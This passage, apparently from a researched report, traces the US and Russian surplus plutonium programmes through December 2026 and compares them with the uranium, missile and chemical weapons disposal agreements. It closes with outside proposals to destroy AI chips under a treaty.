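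By suspending the agreement, Russia also lost its influence over the American programme. While the agreement was in force, supporters of the MOX plant could argue that the United States had a treaty obligation to finish it. Podvig had said in April that Russia might keep the agreement and withhold consent, leaving the Americans to spend billions more on a plant they did not want. When Putin suspended it instead, Podvig told Tabirian that the logic "just escapes me". NNSA said Russia's decision only strengthened the administration's intention to switch to dilution, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called the savings a silver lining.

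A third explanation is that neither government valued the agreement enough to keep it. This fits the United States well, since it was already looking for a way out of its most expensive obligation, although it still intended to dispose of the plutonium. Russia had already paid for its fuel factory and wanted the BN-800 for its own energy programme, so suspension saved it little money. Suspension did free Russia from inspections, which had never begun, and from limits on how it ran its reactors and reprocessed fuel. Podvig expected the Russian programme to continue as before, with no IAEA monitoring.

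Russia also had little to lose by suspending the agreement. As far as outsiders could tell, neither country had yet disposed of any of its 34 tonnes. Russia had made a couple of hundred fuel assemblies for the BN-800, but had published nothing to show that they contained weapons plutonium. Lyman pointed out that after the suspension Russia could make the fuel with reactor-grade plutonium from its civilian stocks and leave the weapons material in storage. Because the same factory and reactor could use either material, Russia's choice between them is a test of how much it valued disposal for its own sake.

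## 2016 to December 2026: what each country did with its plutonium

After suspending the agreement, Russia kept making plutonium fuel, but it used plutonium from civilian power stations and left its weapons material in storage. The United States diluted small amounts of surplus plutonium, halted that programme in May 2025 and then offered nearly 20 tonnes to private companies as reactor fuel. By December 2026 almost all of the 68 tonnes was still in storage.

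### Russian fuel after the suspension

Russia makes its MOX fuel in rock tunnels about 200 metres underground at Zheleznogorsk, a closed city in Siberia. The fuel goes to the BN-800 reactor at the Beloyarsk power station in the Urals. The reactor started up with mostly uranium in its core. In January 2020 the operators loaded the first 18 MOX assemblies from the factory's regular production, and by September 2022 the whole core was MOX, which showed that Russia's chosen method worked.

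Rosatom said the plutonium in this fuel came from commercial reactors, and there is no public evidence that any of the 34 tonnes went into it. At the start of 2025, the International Panel on Fissile Materials still counted all 25 tonnes of the weapons plutonium metal that Russia had pledged as unused. The panel had no inspection results, so its figure reflects that Russia had not announced using any of it.

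Those 25 tonnes are believed to be at Mayak, a plutonium complex in the Urals, in a fortified store that the United States helped pay for to secure Russian material. Russia began filling the store in 2006. The other 9 tonnes are oxide from Siberian reactors that kept making plutonium after the Cold War because they also heated nearby cities.

Russia had practical reasons to burn civilian plutonium first. Reactor-grade plutonium contains much more of the isotope Pu-241, half of which decays about every 14 years into americium, whose gamma rays make old plutonium harder to handle in a fuel factory. Weapons plutonium keeps better, and most of Russia's would have needed converting from metal to oxide before the factory could use it. The choice shows that Russia's fuel programme could run well without the weapons plutonium and that, without the agreement, Russia had no pressing reason to use it,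 but it does not prove that Moscow had lost interest in disposal.

### Dilution at Savannah River

By September 2019, Savannah River had diluted only 52 kg of the 6 tonnes of plutonium outside the agreement. After cancelling the MOX plant, the Energy Department planned to dilute all 34 tonnes covered by the agreement as well, as Radwaste Solutions' *Savannah River works to speed up shipments of surplus Pu to WIPP* (2021) describes. NNSA formally adopted the plan in April 2024 after an environmental review.

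The first drums from K Area, the former reactor building where workers dilute the plutonium, reached the New Mexico repository in December 2022. NNSA called the shipment a milestone but did not disclose how much plutonium it contained. In *Plutonium Pondering* (2023), Tom Clements, who runs the local watchdog group Savannah River Site Watch, objected to the secrecy and pointed out that the site had sent other surplus plutonium to the repository about a decade earlier. The 2022 shipment was the first to count towards the government's promise to remove plutonium from South Carolina.

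Work was slow partly because the main equipment did not exist yet. NNSA expected the full set of gloveboxes in about 2028, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Says It Removed Some Lawsuit-Related Plutonium From South Carolina*. Until then the site relied on older equipment. In April 2025, halfway through the fiscal year, the site's interim manager reported that workers had completed nearly half of the year's planned dilutions (Weapons Complex Monitor's *Savannah River execs outline fiscal 2025 plutonium downblend goals* (2025)). The programme was therefore roughly on schedule when the president stopped it a few weeks later.

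The Savannah River Site still dilutes plutonium from abroad. In 2022 it started diluting about 20 kg that Switzerland had sent in 2016, and it had finished by August 2026. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Savannah River Site completes "downblending" of Swiss plutonium* (2026) lists five other countries whose plutonium the site has received and plans to dilute over the next couple of years. None of this material counts towards the 34 tonnes.

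### The order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14302, directing the Energy Department to stop diluting and burying surplus plutonium and to supply it to industry as reactor fuel. The order exempted the department's legal duties to South Carolina, from which it had promised in the 2020 settlement to remove 9.5 tonnes of plutonium by 2037.

The Department of Energy then had to work out how much plutonium it would still need to dilute. Its 2026 budget request, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025), made disposal funding depend on a further analysis of its stocks. A year later, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* set out a plan. The department would transfer surplus plutonium "to support defense or industry purposes", and one existing glovebox would be enough to dilute the plutonium still covered by its obligations to South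 Carolina. It was terminating the project to install the new dilution equipment and planned to give the gloveboxes to a factory for weapon cores.

This makes a later return to large-scale dilution harder, because the department would have to buy and install the equipment again.

The phrase "defense purposes" may matter more than the loss of the gloveboxes. The department did not define the purposes or say how much plutonium would be transferred for them, but the offices that reviewed the stocks included Defense Programs, the part of NNSA that maintains the warheads. Some of the surplus could therefore go back into weapons, as Putin had warned in 2016, without having to be retrieved from a salt mine. President Clinton's 1995 pledge never to return the surplus to weapons was only a statement of policy, and the agreement's ban did not cover plutonium still in its original store.

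### Offering the plutonium to companies

The department opened applications for up to 19 tonnes of plutonium on 21 October 2025 and planned to name the winners by 31 December, according to *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman* (Wilkins, 2025). It did not choose the five companies until April 2026, a department spokesperson told S&P Global. They are Oklo, Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. Negotiations began on 27 May 2026, by which time the department described the amount as nearly 20 tonnes.

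The Department of Energy (2026) announced in June that companies in the Surplus Plutonium Utilization Program would pay for the plants that process the plutonium, from design to decommissioning. They must also submit plans for transport, security and final disposal. The department presented this as a way to turn a multibillion-dollar liability into an asset. It promised binding safeguards and independent oversight but did not name the overseer. Under the plutonium agreement, Russia would have had the right to inspect the fuel plant.

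The government will still bear some costs. Plumer (2026) reported in *U.S. Seeks to Give Weapons Grade Plutonium to Start Ups for Fuel* that some of the plutonium may still be inside intact weapons, and that the department would have to process and declassify it before handing it over. In March the department also announced that it would restart HB-Line, a chemical processing facility at Savannah River, to prepare plutonium for MOX fuel.

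These companies have a better reason to want plutonium than the utilities that showed no interest in MOX a decade earlier. Ordinary power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5%, which is easy to buy. Many advanced reactors need uranium enriched to nearly 20%, which is scarce in the United States, and plutonium could replace it. But the companies have to finance a reactor and a fuel plant, while the utilities would have received finished fuel for reactors they already owned.

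The department is not known to have allocated any plutonium by early December 2026. World Nuclear News' *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding* (2026) reports that in November the department chose eight research projects to share up to $50 million for work on fuels made from plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. The awards do not transfer any of the surplus plutonium.

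### Objections to the fuel programme

Critics' most serious concern is that the programme weakens the American case against plutonium fuel elsewhere. Since the Ford and Carter administrations in the 1970s, the United States has discouraged other countries from separating plutonium for civilian use, because the same plants can supply a weapons programme. Senator Edward Markey argued in a letter to the president that the government cannot credibly do this while supplying plutonium to American companies (Markey, 2026). Ernest Moniz, who had looked for an alternative to MOX as energy secretary, also warned that the policy could encourage other states to develop technologies usable in weapons, according to *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer* (Clarke, 2026).

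It is hard to say how much this example matters. Russia, France and Japan all kept their plutonium programmes through decades of American restraint. But Markey could point out that more than 30 countries have nuclear power, many of them once explored plutonium fuel, and only France still uses it widely.

The risk of theft is easier to judge. Fresh plutonium fuel is not radioactive enough to deter thieves, and the programme would move it from a few heavily guarded federal sites to several private ones. Daniel Speyer, who teaches nuclear engineering at New York University, doubted that start-ups could store it properly (Kovac, 2026, *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*). Edwin Lyman, the physicist who had defended dilution in 2016, said he would worry less if he could trust the government to impose the right standards. Markey estimated that the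 20 tonnes would be enough for about 2,000 bombs, which assumes 10 kg per bomb. At the 4 kg per bomb that the State Department used in 2010, the same amount would be enough for 5,000.

Markey also objected to the cost, citing the department's 2018 estimates of $49 billion for the MOX route and $20 billion for burial. Those estimates assumed that the government would pay for the full programme, so they do not measure what the new arrangement will cost taxpayers. They are more useful as a warning to the companies, which are taking on much of the work that made the MOX programme so expensive. If a company fails partway through, the government may have to take back plutonium in a form it did not plan for.

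Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear-security non-profit, told Kovac that the United States had probably spent billions of dollars removing bomb materials from countries that did not need them. Kovac also noted that no operating American reactor is designed for plutonium fuel. Ordinary reactors could burn some MOX if modified, but no utility has offered to modify one, and the five companies mostly want the plutonium for new kinds of reactor.

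Markey and other critics also raised a conflict of interest. Energy Secretary Chris Wright used to sit on the board of Oklo, one of the five companies. Clarke reported that Wright had sold his shares before taking office. In his June letter, Markey asked what part Wright had played in choosing Oklo and requested a reply by 15 June.

On 8 September 2026 the South Carolina Environmental Law Project (2026) wrote to the Energy Department and NNSA to demand a new environmental review of the whole disposition programme. It was acting for two watchdog groups and two individuals, including Clements. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major decisions and let the public comment before committing themselves. The department had published such studies of surplus plutonium since 1996, but the lawyers argued that switching from burial to commercial fuel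 was too large a change for the old studies to cover.

The letter gave the agencies 30 days to respond and warned of legal action, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Groups demand NEPA review of plan to provide surplus plutonium* (2026). The deadline passed on 8 October, and by early December there was no publicly known reply from the department or lawsuit. The groups had some reason to expect silence, since NNSA had ignored five similar letters about its plans for new weapon cores. They had then sued over those plans and won a settlement that required a nationwide review, as they recounted in the South Carolina Environmental Law Project's *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026).

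A similar lawsuit could delay the fuel programme but probably not end it. The law requires an agency to study the alternatives but lets it choose the one it already preferred.

### From fuel plant to weapons plant

The unfinished MOX plant is becoming the Savannah River Plutonium Processing Facility, which will make pits for warheads. The United States lost the ability to make pits in quantity when the Rocky Flats plant stopped production in 1989. NNSA wants the converted building to produce at least 50 a year and Los Alamos to produce another 30.

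The new factory is expensive even though it reuses the building. When NNSA approved the concept, it expected the project to cost between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion and to finish between 2032 and 2035. In October 2026 it set a baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). That is more than twice the top of the earlier range and almost five times the department's first estimate for the MOX plant, which was $4.8 billion. The groups behind the September letter put the cost of the whole project at $30 billion.

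NNSA did apply one lesson from the MOX plant. Its rules now call for a nearly finished design before it commits to a price, so this time the price rose before NNSA committed to it. That should make the new baseline more reliable than the MOX plant's.

The pit factory does not need the surplus plutonium, because the United States has kept enough other plutonium for weapons. But the building, which was meant to help turn plutonium from old warheads into electricity, will now help make new warheads, using equipment bought for diluting plutonium.

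### Russia's denunciation

On 8 October 2025, the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, voted to denounce the agreement. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, listed the government's reasons as American sanctions, support for Ukraine, the expansion of NATO and American troops in Eastern Europe, according to Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* (2025). The upper house approved the bill on 22 October, and Putin signed it on 27 October as Law No. 379-FZ. The law's single sentence, translated in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), denounces the agreement and its two protocols.

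In a note to parliament quoted by Interfax, the Russian government said the United States had met none of the conditions that Russia set in 2016 for resuming the agreement. It said the United States had also taken further hostile steps that changed the strategic balance and created new threats to stability. The government considered it "unreasonable" to keep any further obligations concerning the plutonium.

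The note repeated the old complaint that the United States intended to change its disposal method without Russia's consent. By then Trump had halted dilution, and on 21 October, the day before Russia's upper house voted, his Energy Department invited companies to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel, the method Russia had insisted on in 2016. If the disposal method had been Russia's main concern, this was an obvious time to reopen the subject, but there is no public sign that it tried.

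Russia could fairly have answered that the American programme was not a plan for disposal, because it had no schedule, no working reactors and no foreign inspectors, and covered only part of the 34 tonnes. Even so, the timing supports the view that the broader conflict mattered more to Russia than what happened to American plutonium. Eight of the nine years between suspension and denunciation also passed before Trump's order, and neither government is known to have seriously tried to revive the agreement in that time.

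The State Department and NNSA did not immediately respond to Nuclear News's request for comment, and no formal American protest is publicly known. Washington had little reason to object. It had already abandoned the MOX plant and halted the method that replaced it, and the denunciation removed a possible legal argument against using the surplus for defence. Under the Vienna Convention, the parties to a suspended treaty should avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption, but Russia's permanent withdrawal left no agreement to resume.

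### Russia's pledge against weapons use

When Putin suspended the agreement in 2016, he also decreed that the plutonium it covered would not be used for weapons or any other military purpose. The International Panel on Fissile Materials concluded that this pledge appears to have survived the 2025 law, because the decree remains in force until another decree revokes it, and the law neither revokes nor mentions it.

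There are two reasons to doubt that Russia still considers itself bound by the pledge. First, the government's note dismissed "any further obligations" concerning this plutonium, which is broad enough to include the pledge. Second, the government wrote in the note that the pledge was part of the 2016 law on suspension, but the panel found no such clause there. If Russian officials believed that the pledge was part of the suspension, they may also have believed that it lapsed when denunciation replaced the suspension.

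The panel has the better legal argument, because an explanatory note cannot repeal a decree. But the best reason to expect Russia to keep the pledge may be that it does not need the material, since it has about 88 tonnes of other plutonium available for weapons.

Nine of the 34 tonnes still appear to be barred from military use. They come from the oxide covered by the 1997 agreement with the United States, which has its own ban on military use, and the denunciation law does not mention that agreement.

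### The tally in December 2026

None of either country's plutonium counts as disposed of under the agreement's rules. The other country first had to confirm that the plutonium met the criteria, and inspections never began.

The Energy Department has not published a total for the plutonium it has diluted. The International Panel on Fissile Materials counts 0.8 tonnes of plutonium that the United States buried as waste between September 2009 and the start of 2025. Only part of that can be plutonium covered by the agreement, so the figure is a rough upper limit on how much of it the country buried. The figure excludes drums that workers had filled but not yet shipped.

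According to the September letter, 19.7 tonnes of plutonium are on offer to companies, and the former dilution programme involved 40 tonnes. Those 40 tonnes were the 34 covered by the agreement and the separate 6. If all the plutonium on offer comes from that programme, at least 13.7 tonnes of it, and possibly all 19.7, fall under the agreement.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Promised for disposition (2000) | 34 t | 34 t |
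| Confirmed as disposed of (December 2026) | 0 t | 0 t |
| Diluted | No published total for covered plutonium; 52 kg from the separate 6 t (September 2019) | None known |
| Buried | Less than 0.8 t (September 2009 to start of 2025) | None known |
| Used in reactor fuel since 2016 | None known | None known |
| Offered to companies | 13.7–19.7 t, in negotiation since 27 May 2026 | None |
| Reassigned to defence | Planned in the 2027 budget request, amount not published | None announced |
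| Still in storage (December 2026) | Probably more than 33 t, including the plutonium on offer | About 34 t: 25 t of metal, 9 t of oxide |

The American storage figure is based on the assumption that the department has diluted or buried little plutonium since the start of 2025, which is likely given the May 2025 order. The figure also includes any plutonium still inside warheads awaiting dismantlement.

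If both countries had started in 2018 and kept to the minimum rate they agreed in 2010, each would have disposed of nearly 12 tonnes of plutonium by the end of 2026.

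## Disposal agreements between rivals that were carried out

The United States and Russia have completed disposal agreements at least as ambitious as the one they gave up for plutonium. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles between 1988 and 1991. Russia had turned 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into power-station fuel by 2013, and both countries had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons by 2023. The uranium and chemical programmes had many of the same problems as the plutonium agreement, including funding shortfalls, late inspections and missed deadlines.

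### Weapons uranium as reactor fuel

In 1991 Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed diluting the uranium from retired Soviet warheads and using it in power stations. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, who had both worked for the Russian government, recall in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal* that Moscow was interested because it badly needed hard currency. The United States and Russia signed a six-page agreement on 18 February 1993. Russia would dilute about 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads, and sell the diluted uranium to the United States over 20 years.

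Only Russia gave up material under this agreement. The United States diluted some of its own surplus uranium separately and voluntarily. By contrast, under the *Agreement Concerning the Management and Disposition of Plutonium*, both countries were to run their programmes in parallel "to the extent practicable", so problems in one could delay the other.

Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Blending down mixes it with uranium that contains very little of that isotope. Russian workers cut the weapon parts into shavings and burned these to make oxide. Chemical plants purified the oxide and turned it into a gas, which was then mixed with "blendstock", uranium containing 1.5% uranium-235. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004) reports that in a typical year, 30 tonnes of weapons uranium and 885 tonnes of blendstock made 915 tonnes of reactor material.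 The weapons uranium supplied 27 tonnes of uranium-235 and the blendstock about 13, so the product contained about 4.4%, which is normal for power-station fuel.

Russia had to make the blendstock by enriching old depleted uranium. Natural uranium would have been simpler, but the product would have contained too much of two unwanted isotopes to meet the standards for reactor fuel. Making the blendstock took about 4 million units of enrichment work a year, while the finished product contained only 5.5 million. Timbie, a senior arms-control adviser at the State Department, concluded that blending was an inefficient way to make fuel and made economic sense only as a way to eliminate weapons material. As a side benefit for Russia, blending kept its enrichment plants and their staff busy.

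The product found a buyer because American power stations already used the same kind of fuel. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the government owned until 1998, had contracts to enrich uranium for utilities, and it could use Russian material to help fill them and run its own plants less. Utilities did not have to modify reactors or amend licences, as they would have for MOX fuel. Russia could do most of the work in plants it already had. By 2004 the material met about 45% of American demand for reactor fuel and generated a tenth of the country's electricity.

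### The price disputes of the 1990s

USEC and Tenex, the Russian state exporter, priced the fuel in two parts, as is usual in the uranium trade. USEC paid for the enrichment work, about two-thirds of the value, within 60 days. The other third was for the natural uranium that a plant would normally have needed to make the same fuel, and USEC would pay for that uranium only once it had used or sold it. At the initial price, Russia would receive $8 billion for the enrichment work and $4 billion for the natural uranium over 20 years, according to GAO's *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000).

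The smaller part, the natural uranium, nearly ended the programme. In 1991 American uranium producers and a union accused the Soviet Union of selling uranium below fair value. The settlement did not limit imports of the enrichment work from weapons uranium, but it barred new sales of Russian natural uranium whenever the market price was below $13 a pound. The price stayed well below that, so when deliveries began in 1995, the natural uranium piled up at USEC and Russia received only two-thirds of what it was owed.

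Congress responded in 1996 with a law that gave Russia title to the uranium and a sales quota that would grow from about 4% of the American market in 1998 to 37% in 2009. Three Western companies negotiated to buy most of the uranium, but the talks broke down in December 1997, and a new deal in June 1998 lasted less than a month. Russia halted deliveries for much of 1997 and again from late 1998 into early 1999. By the end of 1999 it had blended down 75 tonnes. That was 19 tonnes behind the contract, whose yearly amounts the two sides had raised, but well ahead of the 50 tonnes in the original plan.

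Both governments intervened in March 1999, the month NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Russian objections. The US Energy Department paid Russia $325 million for the natural uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries and promised to keep it, and a similar amount of its own uranium, off the market for ten years. The three Western companies received an option to buy most of the later uranium, and Russia could take home whatever they declined.

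Later in 1999 USEC, by then a private company, considered resigning as the American buyer unless the government paid it $200 million for lost profits. The Energy Department doubted the figures, and USEC stayed on without the money. In May 2000 Russia stopped shipments because a Swiss company with a legal claim against the Russian state might have seized the payments. The next month President Clinton issued an order protecting the payments.

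The *Agreement Concerning the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Extracted from Nuclear Weapons* allowed Russia to withdraw at any time with 12 months' notice. In 1999, after Russian newspapers had called the price daylight robbery, a Duma committee held a hearing on withdrawal. Rybachenkov, speaking for the Foreign Ministry, replied that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and that its nuclear industry needed the money. The sales provided almost 3% of the federal government's revenue that year, and the Duma rejected the proposal to withdraw.

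Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that Russia earned up to $17 billion in total, with about $13 billion going directly to the treasury. Tenex reported more than $13 billion, according to Interfax's *USEC makes final payment under HEU-LEU agreement with Russia*, while Rosatom's *Short news* (2014) quotes Russia's Audit Chamber as counting more than $12 billion. *Megatons to Megawatts*, by USEC's successor Centrus Energy, describes an $8 billion programme "at no cost to taxpayers". The $8 billion probably covers only the enrichment work. Taxpayers did pay for the $325 million purchase and for the monitoring.

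The last shipment left St Petersburg in November 2013, according to The Moscow Times' *Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal* (2013). It reached Baltimore in December, three months before Russia annexed Crimea. Some Americans had wanted Russia to continue the shipments, but Rosatom said its own nuclear industry would need the remaining surplus.

### Monitoring that began late

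In February 1996, eight months after deliveries began, American monitors first visited a Russian plant to carry out the agreed checks. GAO's *Status of Transparency Measures for U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (1999) found that about a third of the material shipped by the end of 1998 had left before the checks were in place at the plant concerned. Washington had accepted this because it preferred to get the uranium out of Russia while the two sides worked out the details.

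The checks improved over time, partly because the United States paid for them. In October 1996 Russia agreed to stronger measures in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. Monitors could then have Russian technicians test the uranium with American detectors at several stages, and could put seals on containers. They had a permanent office at Novouralsk and daily access to the blending area there. From 1999, American instruments on the outside of the plant's blending pipes recorded how much uranium flowed through and how enriched it was.

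Negotiators never secured American access to the sites where Russia took warheads apart, which left a large gap in verification. Americans could confirm that Russia was diluting weapons-grade uranium but could not trace it to a particular warhead. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) describes how weapon parts arrived in sealed containers and monitors had to measure the contents from outside. Russia had matching rights in the United States, where its inspectors checked that the fuel went to civilian use.

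Americans had made 359 monitoring visits by the time uranium deliveries were 95% complete, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete*. The negotiators of the plutonium agreement faced similar secrecy problems but never finished their inspection procedures. The uranium programme could start without complete procedures because the diluted product left Russia. If a few early shipments had not been what Russia said they were, the United States would have lost some money but would not have given up any weapons material of its own.

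### Missiles destroyed under the 1987 treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and gave the two countries three years to destroy those they had (State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*). The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, but both would end with none. A total ban is also easier to check than a partial cut, because any missile found afterwards is a violation.

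The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* sets out how to destroy each type. Crews could burn or blow up a ballistic missile's stages, and then had to crush, burn or blow up whatever survived. They cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise. They had to cut through launchers at points other than assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the pieces back together. For the Soviet SS-20, the main missile at issue, crews also removed at least 78 cm of the launch vehicle's chassis behind the rear axle. Either country could instead destroy missiles by launching them at least six hours apart, without collecting test data.

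An inspector from the other country confirmed the type and number of missiles just before elimination began. Roland Lajoie, who led the American inspection agency, says in *The INF Treaty* that at the first Soviet elimination his team had full access to the missile in its canister, which was open at both ends so that they could take measurements. After each elimination, both sides signed a record of what crews had destroyed. The United States sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations over three years. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20s on 12 May 1991 and its last launchers on 28 May, a few days before the deadline.

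The treaty could be carried out this quickly because it left out the hardest part, disposing of the plutonium and uranium. Before a missile reached the destruction site, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear warhead and guidance system, so the treaty eliminated only the means of delivery and required no new factories.

The missile protocol also contained a clause much like the one that later caused trouble over plutonium. Each country chose its own equipment but needed the other's agreement to replace the listed procedures. The clause did little harm because explosives and cutting tools worked, and neither country had a strong reason to ask for a change.

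The treaty ended long after the agreed destruction was finished. The United States accused Russia of testing and fielding a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would end the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019) judges that neither government then made a serious effort to save it. The United States gave six months' notice on 2 February 2019 and left on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). In a statement carried by The Pioneer, *Russian Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the United States* (2019), Russia's Foreign Ministry said the United States had based its accusation on deliberately misleading information.

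By then the 2,692 missiles had been gone for 28 years, and ending the treaty could not undo their destruction. But it did end the ban on replacements, so both countries were free to build new missiles, and the United States planned to start testing that same month.

### Chemical weapons: late, expensive and finished

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, required its members to destroy all their chemical weapons within ten years. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. Both obtained the longest extension the convention allowed, to April 2012, but missed that deadline. By then the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia about 60%. Russia finished on 27 September 2017 and the United States on 7 July 2023.

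The American programme overran its budget by much more than the MOX plant did. In 1985, when Congress first ordered the Army to destroy most of the stock, the Army expected to spend $1.7 billion and finish in 1994. The final cost was roughly $40 billion. Inflation and work that the first estimate left out explain only part of the increase.

The United States also changed its method partway through. The Army had planned to incinerate the weapons near each storage site, but people living nearby objected to the smoke. In 1996 Congress stopped the Army from building incinerators in Colorado and Kentucky until it had tested alternatives. Those two sites came to rely mainly on neutralisation, which breaks down the poison with water or chemicals, and they were the last to finish. Two other sites, in Maryland and Indiana, also switched to neutralisation.

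The United States did not need Russia's permission for any of this, because the convention lets each country choose its own method. A country could therefore replace one technology with another without renegotiating the convention. It may not dump the weapons at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits, and the result has to be "essentially irreversible". Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, stayed at the plants while they operated, and the OPCW had to approve the plans for verification.

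Several other things kept the programme going. Congress had ordered the destruction years before the convention existed, because the weapons were old, some were leaking, and the Army no longer wanted them. Residents near the depots fought over how the Army should destroy the weapons, but most wanted them gone. Storing the weapons longer was dangerous and expensive. Surplus plutonium was cheap to store by comparison, so each delay seemed affordable. South Carolina did press for the plutonium's removal, but that could not reduce the cost of the MOX plant.

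In December 2011, when it was clear that both countries would miss the final deadline, the convention's members voted, over Iran's objection, to let the work continue under closer reporting. Neither country could easily use the other's lateness as an excuse to stop, because each had a duty to all the members to destroy its weapons. Russia also had help with its costs, including about $1 billion from the United States for a destruction plant at Shchuchye in the Urals region.

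Completion meant only that the two countries had destroyed the stocks they declared. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its stock, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Moscow denied involvement. Inspectors who watch a declared stock being destroyed can confirm its destruction, but they learn little about undeclared stocks.

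### The four agreements compared

The table uses Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 as the point when relations soured. Relations had been getting worse for years, but an earlier date, such as the 2008 war in Georgia, would change the result only for uranium and chemical weapons.

| | Uranium purchase (1993) | Missile treaty (1987) | Chemical weapons (in force 1997) | Plutonium agreement (2000) |
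|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per side | US: fuel purchases recovered through sales, plus $325 million for natural uranium and $44 million for monitoring up to 1998. Russia: processing costs, more than covered by sales | Each paid to destroy its own missiles, with no new factories | US: roughly $40 billion. Russia: its own funds and foreign aid | US: nearly $7 billion on three unfinished or unused plants. Russia: just over $200 million for its fuel factory, plus the BN-800 |
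| Value of the material | Over $12 billion in sales for Russia | Military value only; owners kept warheads and guidance | None, and dangerous to store | Future fuel to Russia, a liability to the US |
| Time allowed | 20 years | 3 years | 10 years, extended to 15 | About 17 years at the 2000 rate, 26 at the 2010 rate |
| Time taken | Just under 21 years from signature | 3 years | Russia 20 years, US 26 | Never completed |
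| Who approves a change of method | Both governments, if it alters the agreement | Both governments | The owner, within limits; the OPCW approves verification | Both governments, in writing |
| Inspection | Began after deliveries; no access to warhead dismantling | At every missile elimination | Continuous while plants operated | Never began |
| Notice needed to leave | 12 months | 6 months | 90 days | No right to leave by notice |
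| Share gone by March 2014 | 100% | 100% | Russia about three-quarters, US about 90% | 0% |

Speed clearly helped the missile and uranium programmes, which ended before relations broke down. But Russia destroyed the last quarter of its chemical weapons after it annexed Crimea, while under American sanctions, and continued after it suspended the plutonium agreement in 2016. Bad relations therefore do not always stop a disposal programme. They may stop one more easily when nothing has been disposed of yet, as with plutonium, because then neither country loses much by stopping.

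The owners' motives seem to have mattered more than the legal terms. Russia wanted the uranium money, both countries wanted to be rid of their chemical weapons, and each wanted the other's missiles gone. With plutonium, Russia wanted a fuel industry it could run on civilian material, and the United States mainly wanted a cheaper method. The three agreements that succeeded were all easier to leave than the plutonium agreement, so a ban on withdrawal was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Like the plutonium agreement, the missile treaty required the other side's consent to a new method. That requirement probably endangers an agreement only when the agreed method fails, as it did for the United States at the MOX plant.

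These four cases cannot establish any of this. The agreements differ in nearly every row of the table, as well as in the technology, the number of members and the politics of the time, so several explanations fit equally well. The missile treaty, for example, may have succeeded because its method was simple, because it lasted only three years, or because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race. The uranium deal was a sale by one country and did not require both sides to give up material. Three of the four cases were also chosen because they succeeded, so features they share with failed agreements could easily be mistaken for causes of success.

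A slightly closer comparison is the 1990 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy most of their chemical weapons. It never entered into force, but the United States and Russia later destroyed the same weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This might mean that a treaty with many members is more likely to be carried out than a bargain between two rivals, but the convention also made the earlier agreement largely redundant. A more reliable test would need a larger set of disposal agreements, chosen without regard to how they ended.

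## 2023 to 2026: proposals to destroy AI chips by agreement

As of early December 2026, no government has publicly proposed destroying AI chips. The United States and China discussed AI in the autumn of 2026, but public accounts of the talks mention only general commitments and no cut in either country's chips. The proposals come from researchers outside government, most of whom fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. They focus on chips because training the strongest models takes thousands of chips, which are easier to find and count than software.

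### Destroying a share of the stock

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggested the simplest version in a social media post: the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reached an agreed level of ability. He was responding to a common objection that nobody could enforce a deal to slow AI down. A chip that runs a chatbot can also help train a stronger model, and an inspector may struggle to tell which it is doing, but can easily see whether it has been destroyed.

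Greenblatt thought a well-run broader agreement would probably be better, because both countries could keep using their chips for safety research and ordinary business. Destroying the chips loses those benefits but makes compliance easier to check. It also requires each country to know roughly how many chips the other has.

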